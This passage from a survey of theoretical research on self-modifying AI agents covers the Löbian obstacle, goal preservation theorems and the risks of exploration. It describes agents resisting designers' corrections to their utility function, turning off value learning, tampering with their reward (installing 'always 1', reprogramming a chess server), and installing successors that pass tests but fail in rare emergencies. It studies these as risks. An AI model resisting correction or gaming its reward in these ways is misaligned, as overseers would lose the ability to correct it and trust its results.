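This approach lets the agents trust each other only about theorems of the form "for every time ℓ, a computer-checkable condition holds up to ℓ". "The AI does not destroy the world" can take this form if the environment is computable, because a violation would show up at some definite time. Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of total discounted reward can too, if the rewards and discounts are computable. "Someone will eventually press the button" cannot take this form, because no finite wait would refute it.

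### The procrastination paradox

Reasoning about what will eventually happen causes the opposite problem to the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button, or wait and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting satisfies the goal. Every later version follows the same seemingly good argument, so none of them ever presses the button.

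With a deadline at step 100, waiting would be harmless, because the last version would have no successor to rely on and would press the button. The argument for waiting also fails if the agent prefers earlier success. If each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent, pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.99.

Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, and they show that the agent's reasoning becomes a formal proof if T contains the axiom that its own theorems are true. An agent that uses ZFC cannot prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. They therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way the paradox is solved in ZFC. A repair that gives the agent more trust in its successors can easily bring the paradox back. Moving away from formal proof isn't a sufficient repair either, because the informal argument requires only that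 the agent trust its successor's reasoning enough.

### Weaver's substitute for truth

Weaver's own repair changes what the machine must establish before it acts. A natural first attempt is to let it act on □A as well as on A. This works for the assistant, but not for a machine that has proved "A or □A". Either part should be enough for the machine to act, but it may be unable to prove either one separately.

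Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had also asked whether a theory T could pass from "for every n, T proves A(n)" to "for every n, A(n)". Weaver shows that no consistent theory of this kind can always do so. Let A(n) say that the number n does not encode a proof in T of 0 = 1. T can prove that, for every n, T proves A(n). If n encodes no such proof, a calculation in T establishes A(n). If n does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). Passing to "for every n, A(n)" would then give T a proof of its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can have.

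Weaver therefore adds a predicate to the theory, "assertible", meaning that a statement has a perfect rational justification. The theory lets one infer from A that A is assertible, but it has no general rule for the reverse inference. Weaver also gives up the rule that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, a sentence that denies its own assertibility causes no contradiction.

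The extended system proves that all of its own theorems are assertible. If the original theory was sound, the extended system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Weaver lets the machine act on "A is assertible" wherever it may act on A, so the machine can act on its assistant's report without checking the proof. It can also act on "A or □A", because A is assertible in either case.

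A successor that acts for itself is harder to trust, because the first agent must approve decisions that nobody has made yet. Weaver requires the first agent to show only that success is assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that ..."), the second agent κ₂ times, and so on, where each κ is one larger than the next. The extra layer lets each agent trust the next one. Ordinary whole numbers cannot go down by one forever, so the κs are symbols without definite values. They cause no contradiction because any single proof uses only finitely many of them.

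The agents can then build successors without limit, but each has to prove only that its goal's achievement is assertible some unspecified number of times over, not that the goal will be achieved. Weaver admits that the system is nonstandard, and thinks any solution to the problem in its present form probably will be. He also mentions the more modest option of letting the new agent prove theorems but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean protecting some parts of the code from rewriting.

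### Does the obstacle stop the Gödel machine?

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine faces the Löbian obstacle. In their terms, it is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain one. If it considers becoming a new Gödel machine with the same axioms, it cannot prove that those axioms are consistent, so it cannot trust the rewrites that the new machine will accept.

They add that the machine cannot even prove that rewriting now is strictly better than carrying on, which is what its target theorem requires. This is because it can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, in which case a machine that carried on might find a proof that exploits the contradiction and could then accept any rewrite, including, by luck, the best one possible.

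The opposite reading starts from the machine's knowledge of its own code and state, which lets it predict what some code will do by tracing it, without assuming that later proofs will be true.

Fallenstein and Soares's second argument does not cover every rewrite, because the machine can sometimes prove that switching is better without mentioning consistency. In the earlier example, the machine has 8,000 steps left and the candidate deletes the proof searcher and earns 160 units. Suppose the axioms imply that nothing can earn more than one unit per 50 steps, and that no other rewrite could begin within the next 100 steps. Carrying on then earns at most one unit in those 100 steps and 158 afterwards, or 159 in total, so the machine can prove that switching earns more.

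This proof is possible because the candidate will never act on another proof. A rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, one of Schmidhuber's own examples, is harder to justify because much of its value may lie in later rewrites that the faster searcher would find in time and the slower one would miss. To count these as gains, the machine has to prove that a rewrite with a proved target theorem is an improvement, which is □A → A again. It could instead carry out the whole search in advance and examine each result, but then it would have no use for a faster searcher.

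Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem doesn't fill this gap because it assumes that the axioms are consistent, which people can assume from outside but the machine cannot prove. If the designers add the consistency of the old axioms as a new axiom, the machine has a stronger theory whose consistency it cannot prove either.

The machine can therefore still make single rewrites whose effects it can trace, but the obstacle is most serious for the open-ended self-improvement it was meant to achieve. This remains a judgement about the design, because Schmidhuber never wrote out a complete set of axioms to check it against.

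### Probability in place of proof

Designers can also stop demanding certainty. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described an agent that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. They proved that a consistent assignment P can satisfy a reflection principle for every statement A and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P(A) < b) = 1.

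The agent is thus certain of its own probabilities to within any margin, but not of their exact values. This small uncertainty protects it from paradox. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 1/2". If P(G) were below 1/2, the agent would be certain of that, and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 1/2, the agent would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 1/2, and the agent cannot tell which side of 1/2 P(G) is on. Reflective oracles avoid contradiction in a similar way.

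The agent gains almost complete knowledge of its own beliefs, but no computer could feasibly run it. Fallenstein also found the procrastination paradox in this system, in almost the same form as in proof-based systems.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, is a method, computable in principle, for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It revises these probabilities as it computes for longer. A common test of rational beliefs is whether a bookmaker could exploit them. An agent that gives a statement and its negation 60 per cent each would pay $1.20 for two bets that pay $1 each, only one of which can win. But a bookmaker who has computed the trillionth digit of π can also beat an agent that hasn't, and this doesn't make the agent irrational. Logical induction therefore requires only that no bookmaker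 with an efficient strategy can win without limit while risking a limited amount.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) considers logical induction a good starting point because it handles much of the self-referential reasoning an agent needs to trust itself. But logical induction does not yet specify how the agent should act. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so commitments based on them may be foolish. It also assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements at any moment, and a full description of its own beliefs is far too long to be one of those statements.

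Demski and colleagues also give new tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility and don't need proofs. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, choosing the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what they would observe. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite one of its own later choices. It knows that it will later pick whichever action has the highest expected utility, so fixing the choice now cannot do better. It doesn't need to know which action that will be, so the result is consistent with the idea behind Vingean reflection.

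The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions, one of which rules out failures of coordination between the agent's own choices. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that it presses green on the other occasion, green has an expected value of $2 and red $4, so it presses red. It would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

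Another assumption is that the agent rates its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the best action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean requirement. Each rewrite may change only one response and may not trigger further rewrites, which excludes an agent that replaces its whole program. Finally, an agent that does not strictly prefer a rewrite could be indifferent to it and might make it anyway.

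Fallenstein and Soares called finding a fully satisfying solution an open problem in 2014, and it still is. Demski and colleagues present their theorems as mathematical sketches and say such results are still far from offering significant practical advice. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids exact self-verification and requires only that a system approximately trust its successor over a limited number of steps.

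Approximate trust is enough for a few rewrites, but its errors can accumulate. If each rewrite has an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that 100 rewrites all go well is about 37 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting through a million rewrites, an agent would have to keep the risk of each one to about one in ten million.

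## Would a rational agent change its own goals? 2012–2021

An agent that trusts its successor's reasoning still has to choose the successor's goal. It could pass on its own goal or install one that is easier to achieve. The Gödel machine accepts a new utility function only after proving that the change is useful according to its current one. Several theorists have asked whether agents that maximize expected utility without such proofs would also protect their goals.

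### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several tendencies he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers explicitly counteract them, including a tendency to protect its utility function. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his talk on the paper, he imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The changed agent would destroy the books the original agent wanted to keep. If the original agent foresees this, it will try to prevent the change, because it can judge the change only by its current goal.

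*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) applies the same reasoning to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and that considers preserving ecosystems instead. The machine has to judge both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, so it will nearly always keep the old one.

Omohundro adds that a modification affects everything the agent does afterwards. Since the benefit of a faster algorithm and the harm from a subtle change of goal are both permanent, he expects agents to study themselves closely before they edit anything. He doubts that forbidding self-modification would work, because an agent that cannot edit its own code might build a second agent to do what it cannot, or run an interpreter on top of its code and change the programs there.

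Omohundro also lists three exceptions. An agent might have a utility function that refers to itself, such as "the total time for which my stored utility function equals zero". It might delete parts of a very large utility function to save memory, if it never expects to use them. Or it might change its goals to influence others, for example by adding a desire for revenge and showing it to a potential attacker. He considers the first two unlikely.

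### Hibbard's Proposition 4

Hibbard turned the argument into mathematics in the paper that introduced his model-based utility functions. After each history h, a policy π in his framework returns an action a′ and the policy π′ that will make the next choice. Its value is:

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

v(π, ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(π, hao)

The agent's policy, π*, always picks the action and next policy with the highest combined value. According to Proposition 4, π* always picks itself as the next policy.

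The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some other policy were strictly better than π* as the next policy. It would then be strictly better after at least one possible observation. But after that observation, π* chooses the best available action and successor, so no policy could beat it.

Hibbard assumes that the environment can neither read nor change the agent's program, and that the agent replaces its policy only for a strict improvement. He defends the second assumption by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain. Without this assumption, the proof shows only that keeping π* is one of the best choices, and other policies with the same value might modify themselves.

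Hibbard argues that the agent can still improve its beliefs about the world, although the proposition might seem to imply otherwise. The agent cannot use its present model's predictions to judge whether another model is better. It improves its beliefs by learning from its history, which it already does without modifying itself.

### Modifying the policy or the utility function

Everitt, with Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter, wanted a guarantee for every optimal policy, not just some, because designers need to know that nothing can go wrong. They defined two models of self-modification.

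In the policy model, as in Orseau and Ring's, each action also names the policy that will choose the next action. A name could be the text of a program. Some policies must lack names, because a policy assigns an action to every history, which makes policies more numerous than actions.

In the utility model, each action instead installs a utility function, and the agent then chooses the next action that is best according to that function. This allows any change in behaviour, even though it looks more restrictive. For example, installing a function that equals 1 whenever the agent has just pulled a lever and 0 otherwise makes the agent pull the lever forever.

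A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer counts as modifying its policy, but a program that improves through ordinary reinforcement learning does not, because it follows the same learning rule throughout.

In both models, the agent can make any modification at any step. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but it makes a proof of safety more useful, since an agent that refrains when every modification is available should also refrain when fewer are.

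### Three ways to value a modification

Everitt and his co-authors then compare three value functions. In the formulas below, h′ is the history after the next observation, and E is the average over possible observations. The present utility function is u, and the policy under evaluation is π. The action installs the utility function u′ and the policy π′.

- Hedonistic: Q(ha) = E[ u′(h′) + γ · V(π, h′) ]
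- Ignorant: Q(ha) = E[ u(h′) + γ · V(π, h′) ]
- Realistic: Q(ha) = E[ u(h′) + γ · V(π′, h′) ]

The hedonistic agent scores each future step by whatever utility function it will have then. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but plans as if its present policy will make every later choice. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what the modified agent will do.

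Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with "always 1" by submitting a command instead of a move.

For example, suppose each step is a whole game, a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, and γ is 0.9. The agent currently wins 60 per cent of its games. If it installs "always 1", it will rate all moves as equally good, so from the next game on it will play at random and win only 10 per cent.

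| Value function | Keep the present utility function | Install "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 | Install |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5 | Keep |

Only the realistic agent predicts the result correctly. Measured in games won, the modification is worth 1.5 whichever agent makes it.

### The three theorems

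The first theorem states that installing "always 1" is optimal for a hedonistic agent. Utility cannot exceed 1 at any step, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and this one is worth exactly that. The result holds even if the agent correctly predicts how its behaviour will change, because it can still choose the function by which it scores the future.

Afterwards, the agent may care only about staying in operation and preventing anyone from restoring its old utility function, which would make it a kind of survival agent. It might instead be indifferent to being switched off. Everitt and his co-authors do not work out which will happen.

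The second theorem shows that an ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself. If two policies do the same things in the world and differ only in one modification, the agent predicts the same later actions and observations for both and scores them by the same function, so it assigns them the same value. It may therefore damage its own circuits by accident. Everitt notes that agents designed as if they were outside their environment are typically ignorant in this sense.

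The third theorem concerns a realistic agent whose initial policy is optimal. After every history that the agent actually reaches, the action given by its current policy is as good, by the original utility function, as the one its initial policy would have given.

The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the policy at step t still makes optimal choices by the original function. If it installed a successor that would choose a worse action after some possible observation, it would get less value than by installing the initial policy, so its choice at step t would not be optimal. This contradicts the assumption. The successor must therefore be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to the next step.

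The realistic agent can break ties arbitrarily. If the "always 1" agent happened to break its ties in favour of good chess moves and kept winning 60 per cent of its games, the realistic agent would be indifferent to the change, which would do no harm. Similarly, the simulated agent in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) was sometimes indifferent to replacing its reward function with one that led to equally good actions, but it avoided any replacement that would have made its successor act differently in a way that mattered. It also had an incentive to block any physical process that threatened to corrupt its reward function.

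The theorem covers only histories that the agent's own choices can produce, so a successor may contain terrible replies to openings that the agent never plays. These replies normally have no effect, but a hardware error that changes one move could put the agent in one of those openings.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, give a shorter proof of the theorem and object that it holds only with probability 1, not in every case. The difference matters only for observations the agent considers impossible. Everitt's model gives every observation a positive probability, so the original statement seems correct.

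The theorem also does not prevent the delusion-box problem. A realistic agent that maximizes a reward for winning at chess will not change its utility function, but it may reprogram the chess server to report a win after every game. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that such an agent has not changed its goal, and that its designers thought the goal was to win when it was to increase a number that usually went up with each win.

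### What the conclusion assumes

Everitt and his co-authors conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its present utility function. The "if" part assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly and knows what each action will do to its own code. A rover that evaluates the future this way but doesn't know that a rock will break its computer is no safer than one that ignores the possibility of self-modification. Everitt and his co-authors suggest relaxing the assumption of knowledge next, so that the agent would have to learn what its actions do to itself.

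The "only if" part means only that the other two kinds of agent have no guarantee, since an ignorant agent could be lucky and never harm itself. It also assumes modification-independence, meaning that utility and beliefs depend on what happens in the world and not on the modifications themselves. Without this assumption, designers could set utility to 0 at every step after a modification, which would give even an ignorant agent a reason to leave its code alone. Everitt avoids such a penalty because some modifications are useful, such as switching to a faster version of the same program, and it would be hard to permit only those.

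Modification-independence also means that nothing in the environment reacts to the agent's code. This excludes the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment rewards the agent for changing itself, and Omohundro's third exception, in which an agent changes its goals to influence others.

Miller and colleagues develop this exception with a game. An AI would benefit if Alice acted nicely towards it, so it promises her a reward for doing so. Once she has been nice, though, the AI gains nothing by keeping its promise. Alice foresees this, so she is mean instead.

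Suppose Alice's cooperation is worth 10 to the AI and giving her the promised reward lowers its utility by 3. Alice does not cooperate now, so the AI gets 0. If the AI changes its utility function to include a penalty of 5 for breaking a promise, it does better by giving the reward than by withholding it. Alice then cooperates, and the AI gets 10 − 3 = 7 by its original utility function. A rational agent that judged the change by its present goals would make it.

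An agent will usually change its utility function only if it expects to do better by its old one, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of its utility function. An agent that is far more powerful than everyone else has no reason to change, because it doesn't need anyone's trust. A reputation for honesty can sometimes achieve the same result without a change of goals, but Miller and colleagues point out that people may trust that reputation less if the agent can rewrite its own motives.

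They also predict that intense competition among AIs of similar power would leave them all with nearly the same utility function, designed for survival. This is speculative because it assumes that the agents can inspect one another's goals well enough to reward small changes, and that these changes decide who survives.

Threats could also make a change of goals worthwhile. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* describes a scenario in which a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, the maximizer's current goal gives it a reason to change goals.

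Omohundro's reasoning still holds in these cases because the agent judges the change by its present goals, but his prediction that the goals will stay the same is wrong. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow's analysis of such tendencies still finds a bias towards preserving desires. Claiming a bias is more modest than claiming a drive that nearly every advanced system has, and it fits the exceptions better.

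Once an agent has changed its goal, it has the same reason to protect the new one. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximizer adopts human welfare as part of its goal so that people will trust it. It later searches its own code for hidden mechanisms that its former self might have left to restore the old goal.

### Agents that make small mistakes

No real agent optimizes perfectly. Tětek and colleagues found that whether a nearly perfect agent can lose much by modifying itself depends on the type of imperfection. They used Everitt's model to work out the most an agent could lose from step t onwards, compared with the best it could still achieve.

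The table's last column gives the maximum loss for an error ε of 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, for which a perfect score is 10. The last row uses a correct discount factor γ* of 0.99, for which a perfect score is 100.

| Imperfection | What it means | Maximum loss from step t | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimization | The agent's plan at the start is within ε of the best | ε/γ^(t−1), but never more than 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 0.07 at step 20, 1.75 at step 50, 10 from step 67 |
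| Wrong utility function | Utility is off by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Wrong beliefs | The predicted probability of any set of next observations is off by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
| Impatience | The agent's discount factor γ is below the correct one, γ* | About (2γ*^m − 1)/(1 − γ*), where γ^m = 1/2 | 87 |

The loss grows with time only when the agent optimizes imperfectly. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function still chooses perfectly by its own standards. It won't install a successor that it judges worse, so the ability to self-modify does not add to its error.

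In a simple case, an agent with a wrong utility function can lose as much as the limit allows. One action is really worth 1 per step and another 0.98, but the agent's utility function values both at 0.99. The agent may therefore always take the worse action and lose 0.02 per step, or 0.2 in total with discounting.

These errors can still be serious. Suppose an impatient agent must choose between a reward of 1 at each of the next seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and 1 at every step after that. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent takes the first. With the correct factor of 0.99, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so the agent loses about 86 units by this one choice.

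The loss from imperfect optimization can grow over time because the agent discounts future losses. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) · δ at the start. The agent's plan has to be within ε of the best plan as valued at the start, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1).

In the worst case, the agent installs a series of successors that behave perfectly for 66 steps and then choose the worst action forever, which achieves nothing. Discounted back to the start, the lost value is 0.9^66 × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the permitted error of 0.01. Tětek and colleagues use the lost value as a measure of misalignment, because such an agent no longer serves its original goal.

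The more heavily an agent discounts the future, the sooner this can happen. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same ε, the agent could become useless after 918 steps instead of 67. Designers who care only about discounted utility need not worry, since they lose at most 0.01 in total. But designers often introduce discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and they still care about what happens at step 67.

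Tětek and colleagues compare this agent with one that cannot modify itself and loses at most ε at any time. The comparison assumes that the second agent makes a new, nearly optimal choice at every step. A fixed policy that was nearly optimal only when judged from the start could also behave well for 66 steps and badly afterwards, even without self-modification. Self-modification is therefore dangerous because the agent may replace the procedure that would have kept making good choices.

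The limit on the loss from imperfect optimization also applies only on average over what the agent might observe. Suppose the first observation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an alarm. The agent could install a successor that works perfectly unless the alarm sounds and earns nothing if it does. The successor would lose 9 units after an alarm, but only 0.009 on average, so an agent with an ε of 0.01 might accept it. Because alarms are rare, such a successor could pass many tests and still fail completely in an emergency.

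These are worst cases rather than predictions of what an agent is likely to do. An agent that makes random errors might sometimes install a better successor and sometimes a worse one, and Tětek and colleagues leave the analysis of such agents to future work. They also don't assume that the agent knows how unreliable it is, and they doubt that this knowledge would necessarily help, because the agent would also make errors in reasoning about its own errors.

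### When the goal is wrong

An agent that preserves its goal is useful only if the designers gave it the right one. Suppose they wanted the chess agent to win but mistakenly rewarded it for capturing the opponent's queen, which it does in 90 per cent of its games. They now want to correct the utility function. After the correction, the agent would win more often but capture the queen in only half of its games.

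Under its present function, the agent values the future at 9 without the correction and at 0.9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4 with it, so it would give up as much as 3.6 units to prevent the correction. The realistic value function protects the agent from "always 1" for the same reason, since that change would also lower its score under its present function.

In Everitt's model only the agent can make modifications, so the theorems do not cover changes by the designers. But Everitt and his co-authors expect a realistic agent to resist such changes, and list this as its main risk. An ignorant agent would not resist, because it would value the future at 9 with or without the change. Its failure to account for self-modification makes it easy to correct but also prone to accidents.

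The results for imperfect agents make this resistance more worrying. If an agent's successors can gradually drift from the original goal, designers will need to correct them, but any successor that values the future realistically has a reason to protect whatever goal it has by then. Tětek and colleagues exclude human correction from their model and see their results as an argument for much more research on it.

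Designers might instead let the utility function change as the agent learns what people want. A realistic agent would judge those future changes by its present function, so it would have a reason to turn the learning off. An agent with the fixed goal of maximizing an unknown true utility function, such as Everitt and Hutter's value learner, does not face this problem in the same way, because accurate information helps it achieve that goal.

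A realistic agent may also remove any exploration that its designers built in, since random actions usually lower its expected utility. An AIXI-style agent, which explores too little by default, might therefore delete the added exploration if it could edit its own code.

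## When exploration endangers the agent or other people, 2013–2026

Exploring may lead an AIXI-style agent to do something it cannot undo, but an agent that deletes its exploration may miss better options. Most reinforcement learning research avoids this conflict by assuming an ergodic environment, in which the agent can recover from every mistake. The theory of universal agents does not make that assumption. The first proofs about the conflict concern reward maximizers that explore to gain information, as knowledge-seeking agents do.

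### Inq, which explores when it expects to learn

Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter introduced the strong and weak standards of asymptotic optimality in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) and showed that no deterministic agent can meet the strong one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter avoided this limitation in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) by making exploration random. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less often but never stops exploring.

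Their agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), normally maximizes expected reward, as AIXI does. At any step, however, it may follow an "expedition" instead, which is the plan for m steps with the highest expected information gain. It measures this gain as KL-KSA does. Inq takes the next action of an m-step expedition that began k steps ago with probability

ρ = min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η × the expedition's expected information gain }

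where η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It limits ρ to 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/12 for a two-step one.

Inq never commits to a whole expedition, and has to choose it again at random at every step. Even at the limit, it chooses both steps of a two-step expedition only once in 144 attempts, and all three steps of a three-step one about once in 47,000. Choosing step by step prevents the repeated sharp drops in value that locking itself into long expeditions would cause, though it seems inefficient.

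Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments. As with KL-KSA, the proof relies on the agent's prior having finite entropy, which leaves the agent only a finite amount to learn. The probability of exploring must therefore fall to zero, which means that even the best expedition of a given length is eventually expected to yield almost no information. By then Inq can predict the results of every plan of that length, including plans it will never carry out, and can choose the best.

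The proof requires a bounded horizon, so the agent must not become more and more farsighted as it ages. Geometric discounting meets this condition. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

In mazes without traps, an approximate version of Inq did about as well as BayesExp and a Thompson sampling agent on a 10-by-10 grid. On a 20-by-20 grid, it still matched BayesExp but did better than the Thompson sampling agent, probably because that agent often sampled a hypothesis in which the reward was too far away to plan for, and then moved at random.

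The theorem does not rule out disaster, because even an agent that destroys itself at the first step counts as asymptotically optimal, as Cohen and colleagues note.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

A year later, the same three theorists proved that this is close to the normal outcome. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that for any event E, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause E to happen or find that E has become inaccessible. The theorem relies on the following definitions:

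- A context is a type of situation that a program can recognize from the history.
- An event is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the agent gets destroyed.
- An event is accessible infinitely often if some context keeps recurring from which a computable plan of k steps would cause the event with a probability above some fixed ε greater than zero. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible.

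The theorem also assumes that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches the maximum (the No Heaven Assumption). The agent may get the maximum reward infinitely often, but not nearly all the time.

If E is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated once E has become inaccessible. The word usually fits, because an agent that can no longer destroy itself can probably do little else. An autopilot that can't crash the plane probably can't fly it either, and a patient in a mental hospital can do fatal harm with just a pen. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself.

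They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. The theorem holds in both cases because it covers every event.

The main step of the proof is a lemma called "Try Everything". It uses the same idea as Orseau's proof about AIXI, that an agent which stops testing may have stopped one step too early. Suppose an agent passes a red lever every day, pulls it seven times and never pulls it again. In a second environment, identical until the eighth pull, that pull would give the maximum reward forever. There the agent misses the maximum value every day, so the gap between its value and the best value never closes. The second environment is computable if the first one is, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent cannot behave this way.

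The agent must therefore keep pulling the lever. The lemma extends this to plans of any length by induction. If the agent keeps carrying out the first four steps of a five-step plan, it must also keep taking the fifth. The No Heaven Assumption is necessary because an agent that already gets almost the maximum reward loses almost nothing by ignoring the lever.

If each pull has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n pulls is at most (1 − ε)^n.

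| Risk per try | Chance of surviving 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Becoming more skilful does not save the agent because, by the lemma, it keeps trying the careless plan as well as the careful one. The agent may survive if the danger itself decreases. If the first try carried a risk of 1/4, the second 1/9, the third 1/16 and so on, the agent would have an even chance of surviving forever. The theorem doesn't apply to this case because the risk eventually falls below any fixed ε.

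The theorem also gives no time by which the agent will fail. Suppose the agent pulls the lever with probability 1/t at step t. If each pull carries a risk of 10 per cent, the agent's chance of survival falls to a half after about 530 steps. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, this takes more than 10^300 steps. The result is therefore of little use for predicting when a particular agent will fail, though it is still a strong objection to asymptotic optimality as a design goal.

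A similar theorem applies to weakly asymptotically optimal agents if the dangerous context makes up a lasting share of time steps. Cohen and colleagues add that Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson-sampling agent try everything even when the No Heaven Assumption is false.

Orseau considered it a flaw that AIXI tends to stop exploring, but Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable in a dangerous world. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something wonderful every day.

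### Why KL-KSA may still enter a trap

The theorem does not cover KL-KSA. *AIXIjs* states that KL-KSA is asymptotically optimal with respect to its own utility, which is information rather than reward. The "Try Everything" argument needs an imaginary environment that gives the agent maximum utility forever, and no environment can do this if the agent has only a finite amount to learn.

KL-KSA also assigns no value to being in an inescapable trap, but it compares expected values, so it will accept a known risk of destruction if it expects to learn enough.

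Suppose a volcano is erupting, and the agent can climb down into it today or never. The descent takes almost no time and would teach it 8 bits, but it has a known 10 per cent chance of destroying the agent before it learns anything. If the agent expects to learn S bits elsewhere within its horizon, it will climb down when

0.9 × (8 + S) > S

which is true if S is below 72. An agent with 200 bits still to learn stays away, since the descent would lower its expected total to 187.2. An agent with 50 bits to learn goes in, because the descent raises its total to 52.2. A shorter horizon would make it bolder, because it would lower S.

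Inq has less reason for caution, because it values an m-step expedition only by the information gained in those m steps. A one-step jump into the volcano is worth 7.2 bits and opening a one-bit book is worth 1, so the jump is the best one-step expedition, however much the agent could have learned later. This value also leaves out any reward the agent would lose by dying. Longer expeditions include more of the future, but Inq follows them less often.

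### Letting a mentor explore

Parents solve a version of this problem by making the nursery almost ergodic, meaning that children can recover from nearly any mistake they make there. As Cohen and colleagues put it, breaking an arm is fine, but breaking a neck is not. By the time the children leave home, they should know enough to recognize which experiments are too dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that never explores on its own. It maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs, but at some steps it defers to a mentor, who could be a human, to choose the action. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's policy by watching.

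Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, and that in the limit Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert. The proofs assume that Mentee has a bounded horizon, that its priors have finite entropy, and that its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

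This goal is weaker than asymptotic optimality. If the mentor never pulls the red lever, Mentee may never discover that the eighth pull leads to paradise. Cohen and colleagues know of no agent for general environments that has a stronger guarantee and is not subject to their destruction theorem, and they suggest looking for one.

One experiment compared the agents on a 10-by-10 grid, where an agent that fell into a trap lost 30 units of reward at every later step. Mentee's mentor knew where every trap was but otherwise moved at random. Mentee got more reward on average over 20 runs than Inq, BayesExp, the Thompson-sampling agent and the mentor, and it asked for help at about 7 per cent of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. The test favours Mentee because only Mentee could ask for help from a mentor that knew how to avoid the traps.

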